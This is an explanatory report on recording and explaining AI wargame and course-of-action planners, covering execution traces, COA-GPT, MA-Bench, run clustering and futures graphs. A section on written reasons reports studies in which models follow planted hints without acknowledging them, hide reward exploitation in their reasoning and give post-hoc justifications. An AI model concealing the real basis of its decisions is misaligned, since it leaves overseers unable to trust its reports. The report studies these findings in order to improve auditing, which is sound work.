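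|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | No |

Darkness makes no difference to the last column, so the system drops that condition. The other two matter, so the answer would be that Red attacks from the rear when its scouts have reported and have seen no guard there. If someone asks why Red didn't attack from the rear in a run where the scouts had seen a guard, the system compares that situation with the first two rows and gives the guard as the reason.

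Hayes and Shah demonstrated the system on robot controllers that used hand-written conditional rules, reinforcement learning with a table of values, and deep reinforcement learning. They report that it produced informative descriptions and helped non-experts diagnose faults. The range of controllers is encouraging for military use, since military planners are just as varied, but the demonstrations were on robot controllers rather than military planners. The system's answers can also mention only conditions that someone has defined in advance, so it could not give mud as a reason if nobody had defined "the track is muddy".

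A military planner also controls many units at once. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) found in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that extending the method to teams in the obvious way gave redundant answers and scaled badly. In one scenario, a flying robot needs a ground robot's help to rescue a victim. The extended method's explanation of when the flying robot makes the rescue included irrelevant facts about a fire and an obstacle but left out the need for a ground robot.

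Boggess and colleagues fixed this by using knowledge of the task to filter out irrelevant robots and facts before searching for a rule. The filter also greatly reduces computation. For n yes-or-no facts, the worst-case computation needed to find the shortest rule grows like 3ⁿ / ln n. Three robots with six facts each give 18 facts, for which the formula gives about 134 million. Only two facts about each robot matter to the rescue, so the filter leaves six facts and lowers that value to about 400.

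In a user study, the filtered explanations significantly improved people's answers to questions about the robots' behavior. That is good evidence that people understood the explanations, but it doesn't establish that the explanations identified the true causes.

The 2022 method also has a problem with a planner that chooses at random. Its table marks an action "yes" for a situation if the agents ever take it there. At 06:10 Red attacks from the rear only 46% of the time, but the table still has a "yes". The resulting rule would make the attack seem certain, even though Red does something else more than half the time.

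A "why not" question is harder to answer. Suppose Red reaches 06:10 in another run with the same reports and attacks from the front. If someone asks why it didn't attack from the rear, the system has no missing condition to report, since Red sometimes does attack from the rear in identical situations. The correct answer is that the network gave the rear a probability of 0.46 and the random draw picked the front. An analyst can read that probability in the decorated trace.

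*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) points out that the 2022 system's answers look like explanations of particular decisions but describe likely paths rather than a single execution. An analyst can query the model to learn how Red usually behaves, but needs the trace of a specific run to learn what happened in it at 06:10.

Hayes and Shah's way of logging has one advantage for reading a single run. Suppose `hold()` also releases Red's reserve but returns only "held for 30 minutes". A log of the program's state before and after the call would show the release, provided the state included the reserve's status. The arguments and return value would not show it, so with `@trace` the developer would have to name that status as an extra field.

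Some planners give every unit its own policy and only a local view of the battle. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) used each agent's own sequence of tasks to chart which tasks had to come before others in a run. Where the chart does not establish an order between two tasks, the explanation uses "may". For example, an explanation might read, "Task A must be complete before two agents can do task C, and task B may need to be." They tested the method in four simulated domains with up to nine agents and 19 tasks, and participants in two user studies again answered questions better with the explanations.

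A wargame simulator normally has a single clock, so its trace can put every event in order, but the order alone does not show what a decision depended on. If Red's artillery moves at 06:05 and `choose_axis()` runs at 06:10, the choice may have had nothing to do with the artillery. The recorded arguments of `choose_axis()` are better evidence of what the choice depended on, and in the example they contain only the scouts' reports.

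### How many choices remain

Harradon and colleagues use a measure of decision volume to show how much a policy program simplifies the planner's task. If decision i offers |Aᵢ| options, the number of different sequences of choices in a run is the product of all those numbers, W = |A₁| × |A₂| × … × |Aₙ|. This number is enormous, so they take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log W = Σ log |Aᵢ|

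In the raw scenario, the planner makes 10,000 decisions with 100,000 possible actions each. The natural logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.5, so log W is about 115,000. Harradon and colleagues report cutting this 50-fold, to about 2,300. A choice between ten options adds about 2.3 (ln 10) to log W, so what remains is equivalent to about 1,000 such choices.

The 50-fold cut is in log W, the logarithm of the number of possible sequences. The number itself falls by much more, from 10 to the power of 50,000 to 10 to the power of 1,000. Dividing that number by 50 would have lowered log W by only about 4, from a starting value of 115,000.

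The planner's training benefits from this reduction, but an analyst still has a long record to read. Someone who spent ten seconds on each of 1,000 choices would need almost three hours for one run. Some of those choices would hardly matter, but log W counts options regardless of their consequences. Red's choice between front, rear and delay adds ln 3, or about 1.1, and a choice between three nearly identical parking places for a fuel truck would add the same amount.

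### Where marking goes wrong

An unmarked function leaves no entry in the trace. Suppose a scout had reported a Blue anti-tank team behind the command post at 05:45, but an unmarked, human-written function called `drop_old_reports()` deleted every report more than 20 minutes old before Red chose its axis. The entry for `choose_axis()` would still show "none seen" at the rear, and an analyst would probably blame the scouts for missing the team. The trace's full list of observations would include the 05:45 report, but the analyst would have to think to look for it.

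Developers can guard against part of this problem by marking ACT itself, because every choice the network makes passes through it. Rules in ordinary code, such as "if the road is shorter than 5 km, take the road", are also decisions, but they can be in any function. Someone has to go through the policy program and mark the functions that contain them.

The names in the record can also mislead. A programmer chose the word "delay" expecting Red to use the option to wait for better information, but training rewards only the capture of the post. If the holding position happened to be behind a ridge, the network might learn to choose "delay" to shelter from Blue's artillery, even when the scouts had nothing left to find. The record would be accurate about what Red did, but an analyst who relied on the name would get the purpose wrong. A name can also go out of date if someone changes `hold()`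 so that the tanks creep forward but keeps the old name. Analysts can check a name against the movements that follow each call.

A more technical fault can change the past. In Python and many other languages, a variable can refer to a stored object that the program keeps updating. Suppose the decorator saves only a reference to Red's reports, and three Blue tanks appear at the rear at 06:30. The program updates the reports, and the entry for 06:10 now also shows three tanks at the rear. Red appears to have driven knowingly into an ambush. The decorator can prevent this by copying the values at the moment of the call:

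```python
entry["reports"] = reports                   # can change later
entry["reports"] = copy.deepcopy(reports)    # stays as it was at 06:10
```

Copying takes time and memory, especially when a function receives a description of the whole battlefield. If the planner works to a time limit, the extra work could alter its choices. Developers can check for this by running the same seeds with and without the decorators and comparing Red's actions.

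A function can also do so much that the decision disappears inside it. Suppose a developer replaces the code in the example with one large routine, `take_objective()`, which contains a route-finder that always picks the path with the fewest known Blue tanks. The network now chooses only between taking the objective and defending. The trace would hold a single entry:

```text
06:10  take_objective(target = "command post")
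           returned: "post taken" at 06:52
```

On a map, an analyst can still see the tanks drive around to the rear, but nothing in the record shows that Red had a choice of axis. The analyst can't detect this omission from decision volume either. A three-way choice has become a two-way one, so log W falls from 1.1 to 0.7 and the program looks simpler. The change may be sensible, since a route-finder can pick roads more reliably than a network. In that case, the developer can keep the routine, mark the route-finder inside it, and record each route and its count of known Blue tanks in extra fields. The record would then show that Red could have attacked from the front, and that a human-written rule sent it to the rear.

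## Recording a planner built on a language model

A language model receives pages of text and returns a whole plan, so a decorator on the function that calls it produces one very large entry. Like the entry for `take_objective()`, it doesn't show the individual decisions. It also usually has no visit counts or values for alternative plans. The record can still hold the call's full input and output, and what people and other software then did with the plan.

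COA-GPT is a good example because Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the Army Research Laboratory published most of its input in *COA-GPT*. They tested it on Operation TigerClaw, a scenario in a modified StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units must cross a river with four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective called Lion East. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy, which mostly holds fixed positions.

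### From the commander's text to simulator orders

| Step | In COA-GPT | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| The commander states the mission | Short texts on the objective and the terrain, a list of all units with their positions, and in some tests a map image | The text and image as entered, who entered them and when |
| Software assembles the prompt | Standing instructions, doctrine excerpts and an answer template, followed by the mission | The complete prompt as sent, with the version of each part |
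| The model answers | GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4 Vision writes a COA in JSON, a text format that other software can read | Exact model name, settings, time, raw answer, any reasoning text, and why the answer ended |
| The model calls tools | Not part of the published design | Each call, its arguments, its result and any error |
| The commander reviews the draft | A map with arrows, a mission name and a short summary, on which the reviewer comments in writing | Every draft and comment, and what changed between drafts |
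| Software turns the plan into orders | One command for each unit | The order the model wrote, the order the simulator received, and any difference |
| The simulator plays the plan | Ten runs per plan | The execution trace of each run, linked to its draft |

The doctrine in COA-GPT's prompt is a few sentences long. It lists six forms of maneuver, four offensive tasks and three defensive ones, and explains almost none of them. If a plan calls for an envelopment, the model relies on its training, not the excerpt, for the meaning of the term. Because the excerpt never changes, the log needs only one copy of it. Other planners search a library of manuals and add matching passages to the prompt, so their logs need the search query, those passages and the edition of each manual.

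*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to record exactly which documents a language model was given. The benchmark tests language models on mission analysis, using ten invented crises with ten to twelve documents each. For each document it stores a hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone edits the file. The grading software checks all the hashes before it starts and copies them into its log.

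A logged prompt proves that the model received a paragraph, but not that the plan uses it. In one of the benchmark's crises, a paragraph contains a table of seven partner governments and what each has offered. A brief by Claude Opus 5 cited that paragraph three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners". Someone checking only the citations would have passed the brief. Another brief by the same model on the same crisis named all seven governments, which is a reason to keep every draft.

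The best of 20 models got 62% of the benchmark's 1,257 expert-written items right. Omissions were the most common fault, accounting for about 60% of the missed requirements. The models met 58% of the requirements stated explicitly in a single document, but only 33% of those they had to infer. The benchmark has no briefs written by human staffs, so the 62% can't be compared with a staff's score.

The log should include even the fixed text of the prompt, as the answer template in COA-GPT's prompt shows. The template contains two sample orders, both with mistakes. One uses a command, `move_unit`, that the instructions never define. The other is for an aviation unit but carries the identification number of a mechanized infantry unit. Nothing suggests that GPT-4 copied either mistake, but an analyst who found an aviation unit idle in a run would want to check the template before attributing the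 fault to the model.

The settings matter because a language model writes by drawing one word (or part of a word) after another from a set of probabilities. It computes a score zᵢ for each candidate word and turns the scores into probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the next word is the name of a bridge, and at temperature T = 1 the model gives Bear a probability of 0.73 and Wolf 0.27. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become about 0.88 and 0.12, and near T = 0 the model almost always writes Bear. A planner that crosses at Wolf in a quarter of its drafts may therefore stop doing so when the temperature is lowered, even if the terrain is the same.

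The log also has to name the exact model. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal in August. A note that a staff officer drafted a plan "with GenAI.mil" therefore no longer shows which model the officer used.

It is easy to forget to record why an answer ended. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues cut every brief at 3,000 words, and 27 of Claude Opus 5's 30 briefs exceeded that limit. The provider's content filter stopped nine of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 briefs mid-sentence, without a refusal message. An analyst who didn't know why a brief ended could mistake a missing section on risk for poor judgment by the planner.

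Many newer planners call tools while they draft. Suppose a planner queries a route calculator about two bridges, Bear and Wolf, and the calculator returns 25 minutes for Bear and 40 for Wolf. The plan sends the tanks over Wolf but gives the time as 25 minutes. An analyst with the tool log can see that the calculator was right and the model copied the wrong figure. Without the log, the analyst couldn't tell whether the error came from the calculator, the model or the map data.

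### Who wrote the final plan

Goecks and Waytowich gave COA-GPT the same two comments on every plan to compare versions fairly. The first was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation unit. The second was to send only the scout to Bridge Bobcat, split everything else except the aviation into two groups, and move the groups toward the two enemy artillery units.

By that point a person had chosen the tasks for all 16 units: two aviation units, one scout and 13 others. The model still had to divide the 13 into groups and write valid commands. It did both, which is useful, but the idea behind the final plan came largely from the person. Someone reading a record of only the final draft would credit the software with that idea.

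The map and summary that a reviewer sees can also differ from what the simulator executes. One sample plan, "Operation Multiple Bridges", describes securing several bridgeheads and then concentrating for an attack on Lion East. But each unit receives a single command, which it follows until the battle ends or someone issues a new COA. The commands have no field for timing, so nothing in the orders makes the attack wait until the bridgeheads are secure. An analyst therefore needs both the summary that the commander approved and the orders that the simulator ran, in order to compare them.

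The software that converts the plan into orders needs its own entries. If a model did copy the template's second mistake, a good log might look like this invented one:

```text
draft 2, unit 4299948033 (Aviation)
    model wrote:         engage_target_unit(4295229441, ...)
    converter:           rejected, 4295229441 is Mechanized infantry
    simulator received:  no order
```

If a converter corrected the number without recording the change, the run would improve, but the analyst would not learn that the model makes this mistake.

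### What a reviewer can check in COA-GPT's results

Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the system and played each plan ten times. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 points for each friendly unit lost and each retreat over a bridge. Even with text input alone and no human comments, COA-GPT scored higher on average than the earlier reinforcement-learning planners, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The best version scored 3.4% less than a human expert who played the scenario 15 times.

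The gap in friendly losses was larger. COA-GPT lost the most friendly units, and the human expert lost the fewest. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT lost more because it gave each unit one command at the start, whereas the others could adjust throughout. The scoring can mask these losses, because trading one friendly unit for one enemy unit leaves the score unchanged. The listed rewards also include no points for taking Lion East.

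The 50 runs per version are also weaker evidence than they sound, because there were only five plans. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, as Goecks and Waytowich point out, so the variation in the scores came from differences between the plans.

A reviewer can read the prompt, the doctrine, the mission text and both comments, and can find the faults in the template. That is more than is public for most planning tools. But the published results are only averages, pictures of a few plans and some videos. They don't link each plan's orders to its ten scores, so a reviewer can't trace a good or bad score back to the order that caused it. The paper also doesn't report the language model's temperature.

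### Tools in use or on trial in 2026

The Army took COA-GPT to Fort Irwin, California, from July 17 to 29, 2026, for an experiment called Project Convergence Capstone 6. According to an article on DVIDS, the US military's media service, leaders can now convey their intent by drawing on a shared map. Amar Marathe, the program's manager, describes a "plug-and-play architecture" that lets researchers swap components.

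Both changes mean the log must hold more. The software has to convert an arrow that a colonel draws into a form the model can use, and it can make mistakes, so the log needs both the drawing and the converted version. If researchers can swap the parts, the name COA-GPT no longer identifies one system, so the log must also list the parts in use. The article gives no results and doesn't name the language model, so the 2024 scores don't show how the version at Fort Irwin performed.

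On June 25 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* describes as a set of AI agents that analyze operational data and recommend courses of action. *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) adds that the agents scan intelligence systems continuously and turn what they find into options within seconds. Officials promise rigorous testing and oversight, and say that people will still decide on targets. When agents scan continuously, their input changes from minute to minute, and nobody can later reconstruct what an agent had read when it made a recommendation unless the system saved it.

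Scale AI, the company behind MA-Bench, is also developing a planning system called Thunderforge. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on the company's blog, Tadross and Jonker (2026) write that its agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight to test plans. This describes what the company intends to build. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page advertising an e-book, claims a 36% cut in planning time and "real-world results" at two US commands. The figure is a vendor's claim about speed and does not measure the quality of the plans.

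DVIDS's *More than a buzzword* reports that 32 students at the Army's staff college tested COAs over nine turns in a day, using a wargame agent that instructors and students had built in little over a week. A dice-driven game averages about two turns a day. One of the agent's builders, Captain Regina Ebell, said she had learned to refine her prompts repeatedly rather than accept the first answer. That is sensible, but a staff that keeps asking until it likes the result can end up with a plan that passed one test and failed four, so the log should keep the failed tests too.

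No maker of these tools appears to have published a description of its audit log. A column in The Cipher Brief, *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense*, urges procurement officers to reject vendors whose "proprietary reasoning" is hard to audit, and to demand software that logs why it chose one course of action over another. A language model can meet that demand too easily, because it can write a plausible reason for a choice whether or not that reason led to it.

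### Written reasons as evidence

A language model can always supply a reason for its plan. COA-GPT's template requires each plan's overview to explain why the COA is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the Army's five tests, so a bad plan would come with the same four explanations as a good one. Many newer models also write out a chain of thought, which is working text that comes before the answer. An analyst needs to know whether either text is a faithful explanation, meaning one that states what in fact produced the decision.

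*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 reasoning models acknowledge hints that influence their answers, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question normally, then again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favored it. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, and Young checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged this. The models switched in 10,276 of 41,832 runs and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those switches. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

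The kind of hint made a large difference:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data contain the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorization | 79.4% |

The two hints that the models mentioned least resemble what a planner often has in its conversation during ordinary staff work, namely its own earlier draft and a senior officer's opinion. If the general has said he likes Bridge Wolf, the model may choose Wolf for that reason but write about cover and road surface instead. The percentages come from multiple-choice questions and won't carry over to military plans, but the risk that a model leaves out its real reason probably does.

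The percentages are also uncertain. Young's second method of judging the same answers gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8%, while an earlier study by Chen and colleagues found 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, and the hosted model may have changed between the two studies. Chen and colleagues also found that models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The same could happen with a language-model planner trained on wargame scores.

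Which text the log keeps matters a great deal. Using a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, of 10,506 influenced answers, 55.4% mentioned the hint in the thinking but not in the answer, and 11.8% mentioned it in neither. A planning tool that saves only the polished summary would lose most of these mentions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in simulated crises, uses a better format, in which each agent returns a private reasoning text and a separate list of actions.

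Models also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports signs of after-the-fact justification in 15 frontier models. The models sometimes argued for "yes" both when asked whether X was greater than Y and when asked whether Y was greater than X. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models reversed their answers in 71 pairs of responses, but the reasoning in those pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs where the answer stayed the same. Two drafts of a plan could therefore give similar reasons for opposite decisions.

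*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), by contrast, compares simple hints with hints that a model must work through before using. All eleven models sometimes followed the simple hints without mentioning them, but most rarely did so with the complex hints, apparently because they needed the written steps to reach the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also finds that the difficulty of a task affects whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning.

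This suggests trusting some passages of a planner's chain of thought more than others. If the chain of thought adds up fuel over three days and four road segments, the sum probably shaped the plan, and an analyst can check it. The model can choose between two bridges without writing out its reasoning, so its stated reason for that choice deserves less trust. The chain of thought may also become less informative over time. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the monitorability of its newest model's reasoning had decreased.

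Suppose the planner recommends crossing at Wolf and the stated reason is "better cover". The log shows that the prompt included the general's remark about Wolf, that the route calculator returned 40 minutes for Wolf and 25 for Bear, and that the simulator received an order to cross at Wolf. These facts about the run don't depend on the model's explanation. "Better cover" is a hypothesis about why the planner chose Wolf, and the analyst can test it by deleting the general's remark and running the planner again several times.

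## Choosing which runs to inspect out of thousands

A planner can play thousands of runs overnight, but at almost three hours per run, an analyst would need about four years of work to read 3,000 of them. Someone therefore has to pick a handful, and a poor selection method can make a useless plan look like a valuable new one.

### From thousands of runs to a few strategies

According to *AI Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro Symbolic Methods*, AI systems can consider far more options than current human planning processes. Suppose an AI planner plays Red against a human-written Blue plan several thousand times and wins only a few runs. Software sorts the runs into five clusters, each made up of runs in which a force fights in much the same way. Experts then judge whether the plan in each cluster is militarily sound (quality), whether it beats Blue (effectiveness) and whether an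 officer can follow why it works (explainability). Three clusters meet all three criteria, and the experts repair the Blue plan to counter them.

It makes sense to judge those qualities separately. A plan can win often and still be unacceptable to any commander, for example because it sacrifices most of the force. Another can be sound but so hard to follow that Blue's planners can't tell what to fix.

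Going from thousands of runs to three clusters would save a lot of reading, and a repaired plan is more useful than a score. But this outcome alone would not show that the traces had helped, because the experts might have found the same weaknesses from map replays alone or by discussing the Blue plan. A fair test would give one group of officers the replays and another the replays plus the decorated traces, then count the real weaknesses each group found.

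On its website, Charles River Analytics credits its MERLINS-STAFF planning system with "creative, statistically significant improvements". That claim is about the system's output and doesn't show whether reading traces helped anyone.

A repaired plan needs to be tested again, because it can score higher without becoming harder to beat. In one of Vidra's experiments, software took the two most promising Blue plans in each scenario and added actions to counter Red's strongest criticism. The scoring formula selected a revised plan in 76% of scenarios, but the repairs had no detectable effect on the measured pressure from Red, which fell by 0.002 from about 0.6 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.010). People who repair a Blue plan should play it against Red again and then train Red's planner against it, since a planner trained to beat the old plan may not have searched for weaknesses in the new one.

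### Grouping runs by what the force did

*A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues, 2022) explains in detail how software can form clusters. It uses a StarCraft II scenario in which a friendly force has 250 steps to destroy an enemy command center at the far end of the map. Three lanes lead there, and impassable terrain blocks each lane in half of the runs. Two siege tanks guard the command center in half of the runs. Two lesser objectives lie halfway to the command center, and one is sometimes a starport, which gives the force aircraft that the enemy cannot shoot down.

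Three software players each played 1,000 runs. One followed six hand-written rules and destroyed the command center in 52% of its runs. A player trained by reinforcement learning did so in 13%, and a player that picked actions at random did so in 4%.

The software first translated each step of a run into 51 features. About half describe the situation, such as whether the force has aircraft or whether terrain blocks its way. The others describe what the force is doing, such as advancing on the command center.

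It then turned each run into a list of numbers, so that it could compare runs of different lengths. For each feature f of the situation, it added up

Σ γᵗ fₜ

where fₜ is 1 if the feature is true at step t and 0 if not, and γ is 0.99. A feature that is true only at the start adds 1, and one that is true only at step 100 adds 0.37. The sum therefore reflects both how long something lasted and how early it happened.

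For actions, the order matters more. For every pair of action features, u and v, the software found each case in which u came before v. A case with u at step l and v at step m scored e^−(m − l), and the software averaged these scores over the run. An attack on the starport followed two steps later by an air attack scores 0.14, while a gap of five steps scores 0.007. The software scored the reverse order, with the air attack first, separately. Each of the trained player's runs became a list of 5,365 numbers.

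The last step was to group similar lists. The software started with each run in its own cluster and repeatedly merged the most similar clusters. Sequeira and colleagues tried stopping at two to ten clusters and kept the number that made the clusters most compact and best separated, which was four for both the hand-written and the trained player. For each player, they clustered 900 runs and held back the other 100 for evaluation.

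| Player | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 245 | With the way blocked and no starport, the force often took a lesser objective but usually lost all its units |
| Hand-written | 224 | The force stayed put, or took a lesser objective and then stayed put |
| Hand-written | 224 | With the way open, the force went straight for the command center |
| Hand-written | 207 | The force took the starport, then destroyed the command center with aircraft |
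| Trained | 535 | The force usually tried for a lesser objective, then wandered about and seemed to avoid the enemy |
| Trained | 205 | The force lost all its units attacking a lesser objective |
| Trained | 158 | The force took the starport, then attacked with aircraft |
| Trained | 2 | Too few runs to describe |

An analyst could watch one or two runs from each cluster and get a fair idea of all 900. The table also shows why it is better to cluster every run, not only the wins. In the trained player's starport cluster, the force destroyed the command center in 70% of the 158 runs, or about 110, which is nearly all of the roughly 117 wins expected among the player's 900 runs. Keeping only the wins would have discarded the other 48 or so runs in the cluster, which are the obvious ones to compare with the wins because they used the same approach and failed.

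Clusters can also reflect differences between scenarios. The hand-written player used the same six rules every time, so its four clusters largely sort the runs by whether a lane was open or a starport was present. This is less of a problem when Blue's plan and the starting positions stay fixed, as they can when Red attacks a single Blue plan.

### Describing a cluster in one sentence

A cluster has no name, and someone has to work out what its runs have in common. Sequeira and colleagues did this with temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens before, after or during something else. Their software filled in two templates:

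- At some point a condition holds, and the force then takes a certain action for a set time.
- At some point the force starts an action and keeps it up until it reaches a goal.

For the hand-written player's starport cluster, one of the best formulas was, in slightly simplified notation:

F(aircraft present AND X(G[0, 60; 1.0](aircraft target the command center)))

F means "at some point", and X means "from the next step". G[0, 60; 1.0] means that what follows holds 100% of the time for 60 steps. The whole formula means that at some point the force has aircraft, and from the next step those aircraft attack the command center for 60 steps without a break. This was true of every run in the cluster and none of the random player's runs.

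The threshold of 1.0 can be lowered to as little as 0.7. At 1.0, a player that did something 95% of the time would fail any formula containing "always".

Many statements are true of a whole cluster but useless, because they are true of almost any battle. The software therefore compared each formula with the random player's runs. If a share p of the cluster and a share q of the random runs satisfy the formula, its score is

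D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

and the software ignores formulas that fit the random runs better. In the cluster where the force drove straight up an open lane, it came close to the command center in all the runs. But so did the random player in half of its runs, so this scored only 0.70. The force destroyed the command center in 72% of the cluster's runs, against 4% for the random player, and that scored 1.83.

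The largest scores should be read with some caution. The starport formula scored 23.03 only because the software replaces a q of zero with a tiny number, apparently one in ten billion. Finding no cases in about 1,000 random runs doesn't rule out a true rate of 0.3%, and using that rate for q would give a score just under 6. The formula would still be very good, but a score of 23 doesn't mean there is four times as much evidence for it as a score of 6 would.

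The starport formula also matches one of the hand-written player's six rules, which was to attack the command center with aircraft alone whenever it had any. Recovering a known rule from traces is good evidence that the method works. But Sequeira and colleagues had chosen the features partly by looking at those rules, which made the test easier. Analysts won't have a list of rules for a planner whose strategy is still unknown.

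The paper probably swaps the labels on two of the trained player's clusters, one of 205 lost runs and one of two runs. According to the formulas published for the 205 runs, the player destroyed both lesser objectives every time, but it destroyed both in only 5% of its 1,000 runs, or about 50. According to the formulas published for the two runs, the force lost all its units every time, which fits the 205. If the labels are swapped, the tactic the paper reports for the 205 runs, taking a lesser objective and then going after the command center's defenders, comes from two runs. An analyst can catch this kind of error by checking each description against a count from the traces.

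Sequeira and colleagues point out several weaknesses in their own method. The clustering compares whole runs, but a strategy may take up only part of a run, so a cluster can mix several strategies. Complete strategies involve too many possible combinations to search, so the software looks for short tactics and leaves people to put them together. They would like to study each major decision separately, but a random player may never reach the same decision, which leaves nothing to compare with. The formulas can use only features that somebody has defined.

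Decorated traces would ease the last problem. In the attack on the command post, `choose_axis()` returns "front", "rear" or "delay", so the software would not have to infer Red's choice from the direction of its tanks. An analyst could start by sorting the runs by this value, which takes minutes and may be enough.

### Following the likeliest futures

Deep Green, a DARPA program started in the 2000s, was designed to narrow down the possible futures while the simulator was still running. Nextgov's *The Network is the Battlefield* (2007) describes a model that generates many possible futures and arranges them in a graph, which a commander can explore in "what-if" drills. *Encoding Plans Using the Military Scenario Definition Language (MSDL)* (Arcila and Reece, 2010) states that the simulator needed at least one friendly and one enemy course of action to build this "futures graph". A component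 called Crystal Ball then calculated how likely each outcome was.

Pratt, Franceschini and colleagues describe a design for the graph in *A Multi Threaded and Resolution Approach to Simulated Futures Evaluation*. Each box is a task, such as moving to a road junction, with a condition for stopping and a list of the tasks that could come next. Each link has a likelihood. Where the battle could go more than one way, the simulator copies itself, and each copy follows a different path. The copies share everything computed before the split, which saves time. Some paths loop back, as when a unit clears a building and has to clear it again after the enemy returns. Others can't lead to the goal.

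The design saves more time by simulating unlikely or distant events crudely:

| Likelihood of the future | Near term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Individual soldiers and vehicles | Whole units | Rough model |
| 25 to 50% | Whole units | Rough model | Rough model |
| Under 25% | Rough model | Rough model | Rough model |

Pratt and colleagues compare the rough model to the board game Risk and call the percentages provisional. The simulator ignores futures below a minimum likelihood, but it can return to one that becomes more likely as the operation unfolds. According to DARPA's description, quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*, Crystal Ball was also meant to prune the graph and identify futures for which the commander should develop more options.

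This is a reasonable way to help a commander prepare for what will probably happen next, but it is a poor way to find weaknesses in a Blue plan, because a clever Red attack may be rare among the simulated futures. A path's likelihood also shrinks quickly as the path gets longer. Even if a battle takes the more likely turn at four successive junctions, each time with a probability of 70%, the whole path has a probability of only 24%, which puts it in the bottom row.

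Pratt and colleagues acknowledge that some unlikely futures have severe consequences and need attention, but in their table those futures get the least detailed simulation. One remedy is to rank futures by likelihood multiplied by damage. A future with a 5% chance of 400 casualties would then rank above one with a 60% chance of 10, because its expected casualties are 20 rather than 6.

The likelihoods also depend on the enemy COA that someone entered. They may indicate how a defense of the hill would go, but not whether the enemy will defend it.

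When the simulator abandons a path, it leaves a box in the graph that records the situation at that point and the reason for stopping. This feature would be useful in any system, because analysts who receive a shortlist of runs should also get a list of what the software discarded and why. Pratt and colleagues report no test of their design, so their paper gives no evidence that commanders who used the graph made better choices.

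### Keeping the best of eight replies

A planner can also narrow the choice by generating several Red replies and keeping the best one, as in Vidra's benchmark. Its 50 scenarios come from five templates that range from fighting at sea to evacuating civilians. The software gives every plan a quality score

q = 0.5e − 0.3c − 0.2r

where e is effectiveness, c is cost and r is risk. Blue's advantage is (q_Blue − q_Red + 2) / 4, so 0.5 means the sides are even. Choosing the best of eight replies lowered that advantage from 0.516 to 0.485.

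More replies helped Red, but with diminishing returns. Going from one reply to two cut Blue's advantage by 0.018, while going from eight to sixteen cut it by 0.006.

The formula calculates Red's and Blue's scores separately and then subtracts, so the reply that ranks first among the eight would also rank first against any other Blue plan. This is a serious limitation for an analyst inspecting a particular Blue plan, because the method finds a Red plan that is good in general but can't find the one that exploits a late reserve or an unguarded bridge. To find that one, the software would have to play every reply against Blue in a simulator and rank the results.

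The choice of score also determines which plans the analyst sees. When Vidra's software weighed military doctrine as well as quality, it picked a different Red reply in 28 of 50 scenarios (56%), although Blue's win rate hardly changed (0.80 instead of 0.82).

To avoid relying on a single score, one can keep every reply that no other reply beats on all counts. On average, about two of the eight replies passed this test. An officer can read that many plans and, if one is stronger and the other closer to doctrine, judge which quality matters more.

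Vidra also reports that a setting meant to change how a scenario was framed was saved with the results but had no effect on the plans. The fault was discovered because the benchmark stored the settings, plans and scores separately. Before treating 3,000 runs as 3,000 different tests, an analyst should check that the settings had an effect.

### Wins that come from luck

Suppose Red's planner produces 3,000 bad plans and plays each one once. If each has a 1% chance of winning through a lucky hit or two, about 30 will win, usually between 20 and 40.

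An analyst who reads only those 30 runs will see 30 Red victories, each with a plausible explanation. In one, Red surprised the command post from the rear. In another, artillery happened to destroy Blue's reserve. Clustering won't identify the lucky wins, because software can group them as easily as real ones.

Sequeira and colleagues' random player had no strategy, yet it destroyed the command center in 40 of its 1,000 runs (4%). Some of those scenarios were probably easy, since about a quarter of them had an open center lane and no tanks.

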